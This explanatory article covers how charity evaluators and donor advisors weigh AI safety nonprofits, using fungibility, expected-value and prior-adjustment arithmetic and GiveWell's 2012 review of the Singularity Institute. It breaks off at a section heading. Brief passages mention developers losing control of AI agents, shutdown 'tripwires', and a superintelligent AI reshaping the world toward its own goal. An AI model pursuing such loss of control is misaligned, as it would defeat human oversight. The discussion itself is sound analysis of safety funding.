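# How charity evaluators and donor advisors choose which AI safety organizations to recommend

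## Who advises donors on AI safety, and what they have to judge

Charity evaluators research giving opportunities, then publish recommendations or make grants. Donor advisors do similar research for particular donors, usually wealthy ones. A handful of both now cover AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most group it with pandemics and nuclear war under global catastrophic risks.

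The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of November 2026 estimated that it gave $409 million in this area in 2025. The next largest funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. So a donor with $1,000, or even $1 million, has to judge both whether an organization's work is good and whether a much richer funder would have paid for it anyway.

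### What AI safety nonprofits do

Some of these nonprofits do technical research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide most of its funding, and it takes no money from AI companies, although it uses their models for free.

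Others work on policy. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes funding scenario exercises and dialogues that prepare policymakers for advanced AI, and advocacy that can survive a change of government. A third group trains people. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for twelve weeks and gives them a stipend, housing and a computing budget.

None of this work gives donors a measure as usable as the number of lives a health charity saves. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health and poverty programs in poor countries, estimates that the $427 million it directed in 2025 will save 86,000 lives. That estimate also comes from a model, but it concerns deaths that happen every year at a known rate. If an AI catastrophe never happens, there is no comparable record to show whether one was coming or which organization prevented it.

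The nonprofits can count their own output. METR's *Why donate?* cites its research, including the finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. MATS reports 446 fellows in four years, more than 150 papers, and about 80% of alumni now working in AI safety or security. These are real achievements, but whether they make the world safer is a matter of argument. People who apply to a program like MATS already want to work on AI safety, and the 80% figure doesn't show how many would have done so without it. In MATS's own alumni survey, three graduates described themselves as working on AI capabilities, that is, on making the systems more powerful. That is a small number, but one very productive graduate, whether in safety or capabilities, could matter more than dozens of ordinary ones.

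### Who advises whom

GiveWell is the best known of the evaluators and the only one discussed here that does not work on AI. It is relevant because it popularized much of the vocabulary and set the standard by which donors judge other evaluators. Its donors let it decide how to allocate about 95% of the money it raised in 2025.

Founders Pledge serves entrepreneurs. Its *Why join* states that members commit to give away part of their personal proceeds from selling a company or shares, or part of their current wealth if they have already sold. The organization's *Empowering entrepreneurs to do immense good*, updated in October 2026, reports that more than 2,300 members have pledged $13.6 billion and that $2 billion has moved to charity. The gap is mostly due to timing, since a founder may pledge years before having anything to sell.

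According to Manifund, Longview looks for donors giving at least $1 million a year for its advisory service and opens its private funds to those giving over $100,000. Giving What We Can serves the general public. Its researchers cannot evaluate every charity in the field, so they assess other evaluators and pass on the recommendations of those they trust. EA Funds is a grantmaker that accepts donations of any size. Since August 2026, its AI fund has been the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds says the new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000 to individuals and new projects.

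These organizations do four different jobs, though people tend to call all of them "recommending." An evaluator can recommend a charity, which the donor then pays. It can also recommend a fund, which means vouching for the fund managers' judgment, because they decide where the donor's money goes. The staff of a pooled fund choose the grants themselves, using money from many donors. Private advisors write a report for one philanthropist, who can reject their advice, and outsiders may never see the report.

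Several advisors do more than one of these jobs, and money can pass through a chain of them. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund is a pooled fund that has so far passed its donors' money to two other pooled funds, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers then chose the grants. Donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund were relying on Giving What We Can's judgment of those managers, and on the managers' judgment of the organizations that received the money.

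### Where a $100,000 gift goes

Advisors of every kind have to estimate what a donation changes. Suppose a small research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities needs $1 million for next year and has raised $900,000. A large foundation is about to give the remaining $100,000, but a private donor, impressed by the group's past work, gives that amount first.

In one version, the foundation sees that the funding gap has closed and withdraws. The research group has $1 million, the same amount it would have had without the donor. The foundation gives the $100,000 it had expected to spend to the next project on its list, such as a training course. The donor gave to the research group but has in effect paid for the course.

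In the other version, the foundation pays regardless, so the group has $1.1 million instead of $1 million. The gift buys whatever the group does with the extra $100,000. The group might hire another researcher, or it might not find one worth hiring and leave the money in the bank.

The standard terms describe parts of this story. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the donation. Here, the group would still have been fully funded. *Fungibility* is the tendency of a gift to free another funder's money for other uses, as in the first version. *Room for more funding* is how much more money the group could use well, and it determines the outcome in the second version. GiveWell's example is Smile Train, a surgery charity it judged to be short of surgeons rather than money. *Marginal cost-effectiveness* is the good done by the next dollar, rather than by the average dollar already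 spent.

Made-up scores help show why the average is misleading. Suppose the group's work so far has done 10 points of good per $100,000, because the founders began with their best ideas. The next $100,000 would do 6 points of good, and the same amount spent on the foundation's training course would do 5.

| | Group's budget without the gift | Group's budget with the gift | What the gift really adds | Points |
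|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation withdraws | $1 million | $1 million | The training course | 5 |
| Foundation pays anyway | $1 million | $1.1 million | The group's next project | 6 |

The donor who read the group's track record expected 10 points of good, but the gift does only 5 if the foundation withdraws and 6 if it doesn't. If the chance of withdrawal is 70%, the gift is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6, or 5.3 points. A second group that the foundation would never fund for political reasons could then be the better choice, even if its next $100,000 did only 5.5 points of good. This is why Longview looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full.

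A gift still has value when funding is fungible, though donors new to the idea often think otherwise. How much value the donor loses depends on where the freed money goes. If the foundation spends only on AI safety and chooses well, its next grant will be nearly as good as the last, and the donor loses little. But Coefficient Giving makes grants in about a dozen areas. If the freed $100,000 goes to an area the donor values at one point, the expected value falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6, or 2.5.

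GiveWell's *The fungibility question* applies this calculation to a real malaria program in two places. GiveWell's researchers put the chance that another big malaria funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. They estimate that the Global Fund's alternative spending is worth about 14% as much as the malaria program. On those figures alone, a dollar keeps about 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo, which is one important reason GiveWell rates the program at around 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. When a reader asked where the probabilities came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell can at least check how many of the programs it declined later got funding elsewhere.

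Earmarking the gift would not help the donor in the invented case. GiveWell points out that a charity that receives $100,000 restricted to one project can move its unrestricted money from that project to another. The same substitution then happens inside the organization.

The scores also leave out some effects. A gift can attract money as well as displace it, if the foundation dislikes being a group's only backer. Even if the foundation withdraws money and the budget stays the same, the group gains another independent supporter. This has some value for an organization like METR, which relies on a wide range of donors to keep its assessments of AI companies credible.

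### From a grant to a safer world

The example supplied the scores of 10, 6 and 5, but a real advisor has to work them out, which is harder.

 

For AI safety work the usual source is a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to lead to the intended result. For the invented group, the chain might be that the gift pays a researcher, the researcher builds a test, a developer or government adopts the test, the test catches a dangerous model, and somebody holds the model back. Any step can fail, and if each of the last four has an even chance of success, the whole chain works about one time in sixteen.

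A grant that will probably fail can still be worth making. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with another that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value is the same, and Coefficient Giving treats the two as equally promising. Hits-based giving applies this reasoning to a whole portfolio, in which a funder supports many uncertain projects and expects a few large successes to justify the rest. Its standard examples, such as the March of Dimes backing Jonas Salk's polio research against scientific skepticism, are impressive, but they are picked with hindsight and do little to show that anyone can identify such projects in advance. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to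 lean towards safer grants.

### Why advisors steer donors to funds

To value the $100,000 gift properly, the donor needed to know the foundation's plans, its next-best grant and the group's ability to hire. None of that is on the group's website. Longview's main argument for pooled funds, set out in *Should you donate through funds?* in late 2025, is that full-time grantmakers can get this kind of information. They can track an organization's cash, its rate of spending and who else is likely to fund it, and they can ask the other funders directly. They can also end what Longview calls the "waiting game", in which several donors want a group to survive, but each holds back for fear of displacing another and the group gets no funding.

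Funds also hear about projects that individual donors may miss. EA Funds argues that people giving on their own tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which is often what least needs more money. A fund with open applications can hear from researchers who don't have a website yet. It can also act within days when a project can't wait for a donor's annual decision.

Giving What We Can, in *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022), adds that the best charity in an area can be at least ten times better than a typical one, so expert selection should help more than it does in the stock market. That ratio is hard to apply to AI safety, where nobody has measured how much charities differ in effectiveness. Giving What We Can still applies its advice to use expert-led funds more strictly there than elsewhere. It recommends no individual charities for global catastrophic risks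 because, it says, the field changes fast and its results are hard to measure.

The advisors all allow exceptions. A donor may know someone who could test a promising idea with $30,000, or may hold views that no fund shares. Nonprofit funds cannot support election campaigns. Some European policy groups prefer European funding.

Readers of Longview's post raised further doubts. One felt that it read like promotion for Longview. The complaint has some merit, since Longview, EA Funds and Giving What We Can all run funds of their own. They offer plausible reasons to give through funds but don't compare what fund grants and direct gifts have achieved. A charity fundraiser warned that organizations relying on a few large funds are vulnerable if those funds change their priorities. Another reader thought the waiting game hardly applies to small donors, which seems right because a foundation wouldn't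 hold back over a $200 gift.

The objection most specific to AI safety is that donors may not share the grantmakers' worldview. One reader wrote that almost every grantmaker's views are closer to those of the researcher Paul Christiano than to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about surviving advanced AI, so a donor who sides with Yudkowsky will find most of their grants unappealing. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, because Lightcone Commons, a funding program announced in July 2026, has Yudkowsky among its evaluators and takes outside money. However, it asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000. People with less to give must still accept the managers' view of which dangers are real when they choose a fund.

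## GiveWell's method and why it is not used for AI safety

GiveWell's donors rely on its judgment, much as donors to an AI safety fund rely on the fund's managers, but GiveWell's donors can check its arithmetic because it publishes the spreadsheets behind its estimates. A reader who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the result changes.

### How GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life

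Seasonal malaria chemoprevention illustrates the method well. Where malaria is seasonal, health workers give young children a monthly course of antimalarial medicine during the high-risk season. The nonprofit Malaria Consortium runs such programs in countries including Nigeria, Chad and Burkina Faso.

GiveWell starts with the evidence that a program works. The best evidence comes from randomized trials. In a trial of preventive malaria medicine, chance decides which children get the medicine, so a later difference in malaria between the groups is probably due to the medicine. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* rates the evidence for this program as strong and estimates that it reaches at least 80% of the children it targets. On its podcast, GiveWell has also discussed a trial with around 7,000 patients that compares the drugs such programs could use.

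GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) follows a $3,000 donation to the program in Nigeria. A monthly treatment costs $1.37 and the average child gets 4.4 of them, so protecting one child for the season costs about $6, and $3,000 protects about 500 children. GiveWell's figures imply about four malaria deaths a year among 500 unprotected children, with 70% of those, or 2.8, in the high season. The medicine prevents an estimated 46% of the high-season deaths, or 1.3. GiveWell (2024) lowers this figure to 1.0 to allow for fungibility, which gives a cost of $3,000 per life saved.

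GiveWell makes many smaller corrections to inputs like these. For bed nets, another malaria program, GiveWell (2021) allows for holes in the nets, mosquitoes that resist the insecticide and people who don't sleep under the net they received. GiveWell (2017) raises or lowers the result by a percentage to account for effects that are too hard to model in full, such as the risk that wide use of the malaria medicine breeds drug resistance.

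GiveWell also adjusts some of the data downward before using it. An evaluator who compares many programs and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, a problem decision theorists call the *optimizer's curse*. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell responds to critics who want it to model uncertainty more formally. It thinks its skeptical adjustments already deal with most of the problem, but concedes that it has not made them consistently.

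Programs also differ in the kind of good they do. The malaria medicine mainly prevents deaths, while cash transfers mainly raise incomes. To compare them, GiveWell uses *moral weights*, which are numbers for how much one benefit is worth relative to another. Suppose doubling one person's income for a year counts as 1 unit and saving a child's life as 100. Then a program that doubles the incomes of 200 people for a year does as much good as one that saves two children. Trials cannot determine these weights, and reasonable people disagree about them. GiveWell has shared a version of its malaria model in which users can replace its weights with their own.

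The results vary a lot from place to place. In March 2020 GiveWell made two grants for the same medicine, one in Chad, where treating a child for the season cost $8, and one in Burkina Faso, where it cost $6. It estimated that saving a life cost $8,000 in Chad and $2,000 in Burkina Faso. Those figures imply that the program saves one child in every 1,000 treated in Chad and one in every 333 in Burkina Faso. The difference is largely because malaria killed more children in Burkina Faso. GiveWell rounds its averages up to the nearest $500 because it doesn't think its models are precise enough to distinguish smaller differences.

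GiveWell uses these estimates to direct a lot of money. It raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49% more than the year before. It directed $427 million and expects to save 86,000 lives, which works out to about $5,000 per life. By GiveWell's own estimates, the average cost per life of its life-saving grants was lower than that, because the 86,000 covers only grants whose main purpose was to reduce deaths, while the $427 million also paid for research and for programs that raise incomes.

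GiveWell's reputation for demanding proof is also a little out of date. Its *Metrics Report 2025* shows that 71% of grant money went to programs other than its four top charities, including research and efforts to change government policy. GiveWell says it is less certain about many of these grants.

### The Singularity Institute

GiveWell once examined an AI safety organization, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It was a small nonprofit built around Yudkowsky's ideas. Its staff expected somebody eventually to build an AI far more intelligent than people, which would then reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had. They wanted to work out beforehand how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goal fits human values.

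Readers kept asking GiveWell about the institute. Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder, first answered them in *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, he added that projects with some tangible result in the short or medium term are easier to hold to account and more likely to succeed.

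Karnofsky then spent two years looking further. When he asked staff to list everything the institute was doing, the list included a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as diet and nutrition (Karnofsky 2011). In GiveWell's 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, Tallinn suggested work on "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He granted that the value of such tools was hard to assess because nobody knew when they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

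Karnofsky published the full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, in 2012, and again declined to recommend it. He made no attempt at a cost per life. Most of the document is an argument about the institute's ideas, and it has three main objections:

- The plan was itself dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that an AI's goal was safe, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%. Complicated plans usually fail, in his view, when nobody can test them along the way.
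- The institute assumed that a powerful AI would be an *agent*, which acts on its own. Karnofsky expected a *tool* more like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Such a tool could help people design safe agents later and make the institute's theory unnecessary.
- The theory would matter only if AI developed in a very specific way. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

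Karnofsky's other objections concerned the organization. GiveWell usually looked for activities that had worked before, and since the institute had none to repeat, he judged its people instead. He found few impressive endorsements and little effort by the institute to test itself against measurable goals. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also troubled him. He suggested that donors determined to support this cause set their money aside until a better organization came along.

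Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, accepted much of the criticism of its management. He reported that it had won court judgments against two former employees over the theft and that several people now checked the accounts. He and Yudkowsky conceded less about AI. They argued that a very powerful tool would have hidden dangers of its own, and that the people able to spot them would be the specialists the institute wanted to recruit. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful.

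Both sides were partly right. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, much as Muehlhauser expected. But today's systems learn from huge amounts of text and from feedback, and their developers don't write their goals as a formula. Much safety research now consists of experiments on working models, which fits Karnofsky's doubts about a theory developed without them. A donor in 2012 could not have settled either point with statistics.

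Karnofsky still thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause. He had been able to consider the institute only because GiveWell had set up GiveWell Labs, an exploratory arm that could look at any kind of giving. The change worried some supporters, and Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts* still lists a June 2012 post titled "Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction." GiveWell Labs worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky came to see AI as a much higher priority. GiveWell never extended its method to AI, because the staff who wanted to fund such work built a separate organization with a different method. Coefficient Giving still supports GiveWell, and provided $100 million of the money that GiveWell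 raised in 2025.

### What a $10 million grant would have to achieve

Supporters of the Singularity Institute often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. At first, a comparison with malaria prevention seems to support this argument. Giving What We Can's *Malaria Consortium* quotes a cost of about $5,000 per life saved, relying on GiveWell's research, which Giving What We Can reviewed favorably. At that cost, $10 million would save about 2,000 lives. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad* (2025) describes a grant of similar size, $10.4 million, meant to reach about a million children a year.

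About 8 billion people are alive today. If an AI safety grant lowers the chance of human extinction by some fraction, the expected number of lives it saves is 8 billion times that fraction. To match the 2,000 lives saved by the malaria grant, it has to lower the chance of extinction by 2,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 4 million.

| Assumed cut in the chance of extinction from $10 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
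|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $12.50 |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $125,000 |

With the first guess, AI safety is 400 times as good as malaria medicine, and with the last it is one twenty-fifth as good. Both guesses sound small, and nobody has evidence to show which is more accurate. If donors value 72 billion future people as well as the 8 billion alive now, the reduction in risk needed to break even falls tenfold, to 1 in 40 million.

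Some extinction risks, such as asteroid impacts, allow a better estimate than AI does. An impact as large as the one linked to the dinosaurs' extinction happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million. If such an impact would kill everyone, removing the risk for a century would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Searches that ruled out an imminent impact of this size cost roughly $100 million, or $12,500 per life, on the generous assumption that any asteroid found could be stopped. This figure is also rough, but its most important input, the impact rate, is supported by a geological record, and no comparable record exists for AI.

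### Why an impressive estimate may deserve little weight

Karnofsky had already argued, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), against acting on the middle or average of a range like the table's when you don't know which row is right. His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews that average 5 stars and one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would choose the second, because three reviews are weak evidence and restaurants that really deserve 5 stars are rare.

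BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, handled this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97, while one with a hundred scored 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, which is what one expects before looking at the evidence on a particular case.

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell used a more general formula. It asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the new estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is e. If both follow a normal distribution, the best combined estimate (the *posterior mean*) is

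(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

The answer is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. A rougher estimate leaves the answer closer to the prior.

Since charities may differ by factors of thousands, it makes sense to do this in powers of ten. On this scale, a typical charity scores 0, a charity ten times better scores 1, and one 10,000 times better scores 4. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts about two-thirds of charities within a factor of ten of the typical one. If an AI safety group presents a rough calculation that puts it at 4, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, the posterior mean is (0/1 + 4/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Ten to the power 0.8 is about 6, so the estimate falls from 10,000 times better than a typical charity to about six times better.

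| Standard deviation of the error (powers of ten) | Posterior mean (powers of ten) | Times better than a typical charity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.7 |

The same estimate is worth acting on in the top row but almost worthless in the bottom one. The 6 in the last column is a median, so the group is as likely to be better than that as worse. A donor who wants to do the most expected good needs the average, which a small chance of enormous success raises to about 53. The average across all charities is about 14, also higher than the typical charity, so even by this measure the estimate is severely discounted, to a little under four times the value of a charity picked at random.

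Karnofsky used the formula to answer *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a huge number of people if refused. Under a naive calculation, you should pay even if the threat is almost certainly empty, because the stranger can always name a larger number. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of size X has an error of size X. The formula then gives an estimate of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating.

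Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting, but objected that bell-shaped distributions are the wrong model for a case like the mugging. He argued that maximizing expected value is still right if one calculates it correctly. Amodei read the argument as a practical one, that writing down probabilities and payoffs can be a poor way to pursue expected value even if it is the right goal.

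The result depends heavily on the prior. David Barry, another commenter, took a published estimate that one type of health charity saves a life for about $100 and assumed that this represented the best 5% of such charities. The typical cost per life saved is then about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. In the AI example, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the posterior mean from 0.8 to 2, which changes the estimate for the group from 6 to 100 times better than a typical charity.

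Critics who wanted to fund work on extinction risks argued that, under a narrow prior, very effective charities should hardly exist, yet vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. They also warned that a donor who applies the formula discounts an estimate twice if the people who made it have already marked it down because it looked too good to be true.

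Karnofsky did not claim to know the right prior for charities, and he thought formal adjustments were usually too difficult to do well. GiveWell has described its starting assumption, that a charity falls far short of what it promises, as unusually pessimistic. The formula therefore can't show that AI safety is a bad use of money. Under the formula, though, an estimate of $12.50 per life is no reason to prefer AI safety to malaria medicine at $5,000 per life, because the estimate rests on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

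### Would a GiveWell for AI safety be possible?

People in the field have often asked why no organization does for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. The usual answer begins with the lack of trials, since researchers can't compare worlds that have an AI safety institute with worlds that don't. GiveWell also funds policy work without a trial of the final result, but in those cases it knows the death rate that the policy is meant to reduce. AI safety has no comparable figure. Trials could still help with the earlier steps in AI safety. A training program with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline applicants by lottery, then compare the careers of those it accepted and rejected five years later. This would show how the program affects careers, which the 80% figure from MATS does not, but it wouldn't measure the effect on risk.

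Another reason is that an evaluator would have to make up the most important inputs, and small changes would swing the answer. One comparison started from $500 million, which would save 100,000 lives at $5,000 each or roughly double what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety. The AI option breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000. The calculation assumed:

- an 80% chance of human-level AI in our lifetime;
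- a 5% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future;
- a 10% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone;
- that the money solves 1% of the problem.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 25,000, which makes AI safety about three times as good as malaria medicine. If the money solves only 0.1% of the problem, malaria medicine is about three times as good. If instead the 5% becomes 10% and the 10% becomes 50%, AI safety is 32 times as good. All of these inputs are within the range that informed people defend.

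Disputed inputs are a serious problem for donors choosing between malaria and AI safety. Donors who have already chosen AI safety can ignore some of them, because they are the same for every organization. If two groups both build tests for dangerous AI abilities, the chance of an AI catastrophe multiplies both scores equally and doesn't affect which is higher. The evaluator still has to judge whose tests developers are more likely to use, which is difficult but doesn't require forecasting human extinction.

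AI safety also changes quickly. A line of technical research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a policy group with ties to one party can lose most of its influence in an election. GiveWell has relied on a study that took about eight years from start to publication, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. But an estimate only has to last until the donor decides. GiveWell finishes each estimate shortly before making the grant and doesn't update it when its model later changes. Rapid change is therefore a good argument against spending years on an AI safety estimate, but a weaker one against spending two weeks.

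Public estimates for AI safety would also probably have a small audience. GiveWell had more than 35,000 donors in 2025, while much of the money for AI safety comes from a few funders with their own research staff. Public estimates would therefore redirect less money, at least until more people of ordinary means want to give to the field.

The hardest disagreements are about worldview. Some donors care mainly about people alive now and others about everyone who might ever live, and evidence can't settle that. GiveWell faces a milder version of this problem and handles it with adjustable moral weights. But in AI safety, people can also disagree about whether a project helps or harms. Some think that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A donor who believes this can consider a grant harmful even when another donor considers it the best in the field.

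### Attempts to do it anyway

None of these reasons rules out rough estimates, and Longview says it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, although its method differs from GiveWell's. In 2021, Nuño Sempere published rough evaluations of several organizations concerned with the long-term future. Others have since published their own attempts without a large staff.

Lydia Nottingham's *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025) reports about 20 hours of work for Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money from donors. Nottingham set out to estimate what an extra donation would achieve at each of more than 50 organizations, but soon had to narrow the task. Nottingham left out organizations that build checks on whether a model is safe to develop or release, and focused on those that try to make the models themselves safer, in particular those that address AI far more capable than people. Of the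 13 nonprofits that remained, six were publicly asking for donations, and Nottingham was unable to rank those six.

The main obstacle was a lack of information. Often a donor can see only the organization's own appeal for money and perhaps the fact that larger funders haven't supported it. Those funders may have found a serious flaw, or they may never have received an application. Timaeus, a research group, got its first grant through Manifund and Open Philanthropy's support several months later, so a missing grant isn't always a bad sign. Nottingham asked Open Philanthropy and Longview to publish more of their reasoning, and suggested that Manifund let experts leave quick verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team." Twenty hours of investigation is too little to show that ranking is impossible, but a longer investigation would face the same shortage of public information.

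Others have estimated the value of people instead of organizations. One approach uses the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives through GiveWell's charities, at $5,000 per life, would cost $40 million. People with different views about future generations can use the unit to compare projects without first agreeing on how many future people there will be.

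The estimates themselves are weaker, because each is an assumed benefit divided by a number of people. In one model, growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each new person averts about 10 microdooms. In another, the existing 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 points, an average of 286 microdooms each. If they had lowered it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the average would be about 0.3.

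A more detailed model from 2026, by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing a career, estimated that one additional AI safety researcher is worth about $5 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. The model accounted for the chance that somebody equally good would have taken the job, the low output of beginners and the years left before human-level AI arrives. The estimate assumed that each doubling of total research effort to date lowers the risk by 5%, a figure for which the student had no empirical basis. It also counted about 90 billion present and future people, and counting only the 8 billion alive today reduces it to roughly $450,000 a year.

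The student meant the inputs to be conservative and used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, attributing it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its published figure was 25%. The student had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked this one. Because the result rises in proportion to the risk, using the correct figure would have made the result more than 30 times larger. The student now offers the calculation only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. Readers caught the error because the inputs were public, which is an advantage over a private judgment. They also noticed that the calculation left out any chance of research doing harm.

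An evaluator could deal with some of these disputes by publishing estimates conditional on a stated worldview. Suppose a grant to a campaign to pause AI development is worth 9 points if making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and 1 point if it is fairly easy, while a grant to a technical research group is worth 2 points and 6 points in the same two cases. Donors can supply their own probability that the problem is extremely hard. The campaign has the higher expected value if that probability is above about 42%, and the research does if it is lower.

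This would be more useful than a single ranking that half the readers reject, and it would show donors which of their beliefs affect the choice. It would also multiply the work for the evaluator, who would still have to find out whether the campaign can change any votes and whether the researchers are competent, and then score both grants under each worldview.

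## Founders Pledge: research reports, recommended charities and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Founders Pledge estimates cost-effectiveness for charities that help people alive today, but gives its members no such estimates for AI charities. *How we think about charity evaluation* calls meaningful estimates for existential risks "practically impossible." Founders Pledge's researchers instead pick a problem, choose approaches that other funders neglect, and then look for organizations that follow those approaches.

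### From a problem to a charity

Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* describes how the organization's researchers choose charities. They first compare problems by their size, by how little others spend on them and by the political obstacles to solving them. They then compare possible solutions in the same way, and only after that look at charities. In climate change, for example, they chose innovation in neglected low-carbon technologies, because a cheaper technology cuts emissions everywhere without a treaty. This let them ignore hundreds of climate charities that do something else. Founders Pledge accepts that it will sometimes miss an excellent organization this way.

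The researchers make a long list from expert recommendations, other philanthropists and internet searches. They judge each charity on its track record, team, room for more funding, future projects, evidence of cost-effectiveness, and any concerns about its conduct or transparency. Usually 3 to 10 charities reach the shortlist. The researchers spend about 20 days on each charity they end up recommending, whereas Nottingham had 20 hours for all of AI safety.

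Founders Pledge narrows the list quickly by looking for what it calls *impact multipliers*, features that tend to make a charity several times more effective and that researchers can check with a yes-or-no question. For air pollution, one question is whether the charity works where the air is worst, which anyone can check by looking up pollution levels. The nearest equivalents for AI, such as whether a charity works on something neglected and solvable, depend much more on the researcher's opinion.

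Most of the AI organizations that Founders Pledge supports work on policy, where it is hard to know who deserves credit for a change. Founders Pledge thinks most successful campaigns make a policy happen sooner rather than create one that would never have happened. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of getting a law passed, and the law does 100 points of good a year for 20 years. If the law would never have passed otherwise, the campaign is worth 0.1 × 100 × 20, or 200 points. If the government would have passed it two years later anyway, the campaign is worth 0.1 × 100 × 2, or 20 points.

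The chance of success matters even more. Founders Pledge points out that a campaign with a 1% chance is worth 1,000 times as much as one with a 0.001% chance, and says its staff practice forecasting to tell such cases apart. But a forecaster would need many thousands of similar campaigns to show any skill at recognizing a 0.001% chance, and AI policy has far fewer.

*How we think about charity evaluation* includes one full expected-value calculation for two invented charities. For $1,000, Charity A has a 50% chance of saving two lives, a 40% chance of saving five and a 10% chance of saving none. Charity B has a 30% chance of saving ten, a 20% chance of saving five and a 50% chance of saving none.

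- Charity A: (0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.1 × 0) = 3 lives
- Charity B: (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.5 × 0) = 4 lives

Founders Pledge prefers B, even though B fails half the time. Like the comparison in *Hits-Based Giving*, the example supports risky grants in general, but it is little help in choosing between two risky AI grants when nobody has quantified either.

Founders Pledge's accounts of its method don't quite agree on whether anyone models a charity's marginal impact. *Our approach to charity* describes trying to build a rough model "in all cases." *Our methodology* mentions "impact benchmarks" that a charity must pass but doesn't give them, so a donor can't tell how high the funding bar is.

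When quantitative estimates aren't adequate, Founders Pledge has one researcher argue for a grant while others, inside and outside the organization, try to refute the argument. It says it recommends only grants whose case is "watertight." The word is an odd choice for grants that will often fail, although a failure doesn't make the argument for taking the risk unsound. The larger problem for donors is that Founders Pledge's published write-ups of its AI grants give the case for each one but almost none of the reviewers' objections.

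### The 2024 guide to advanced AI

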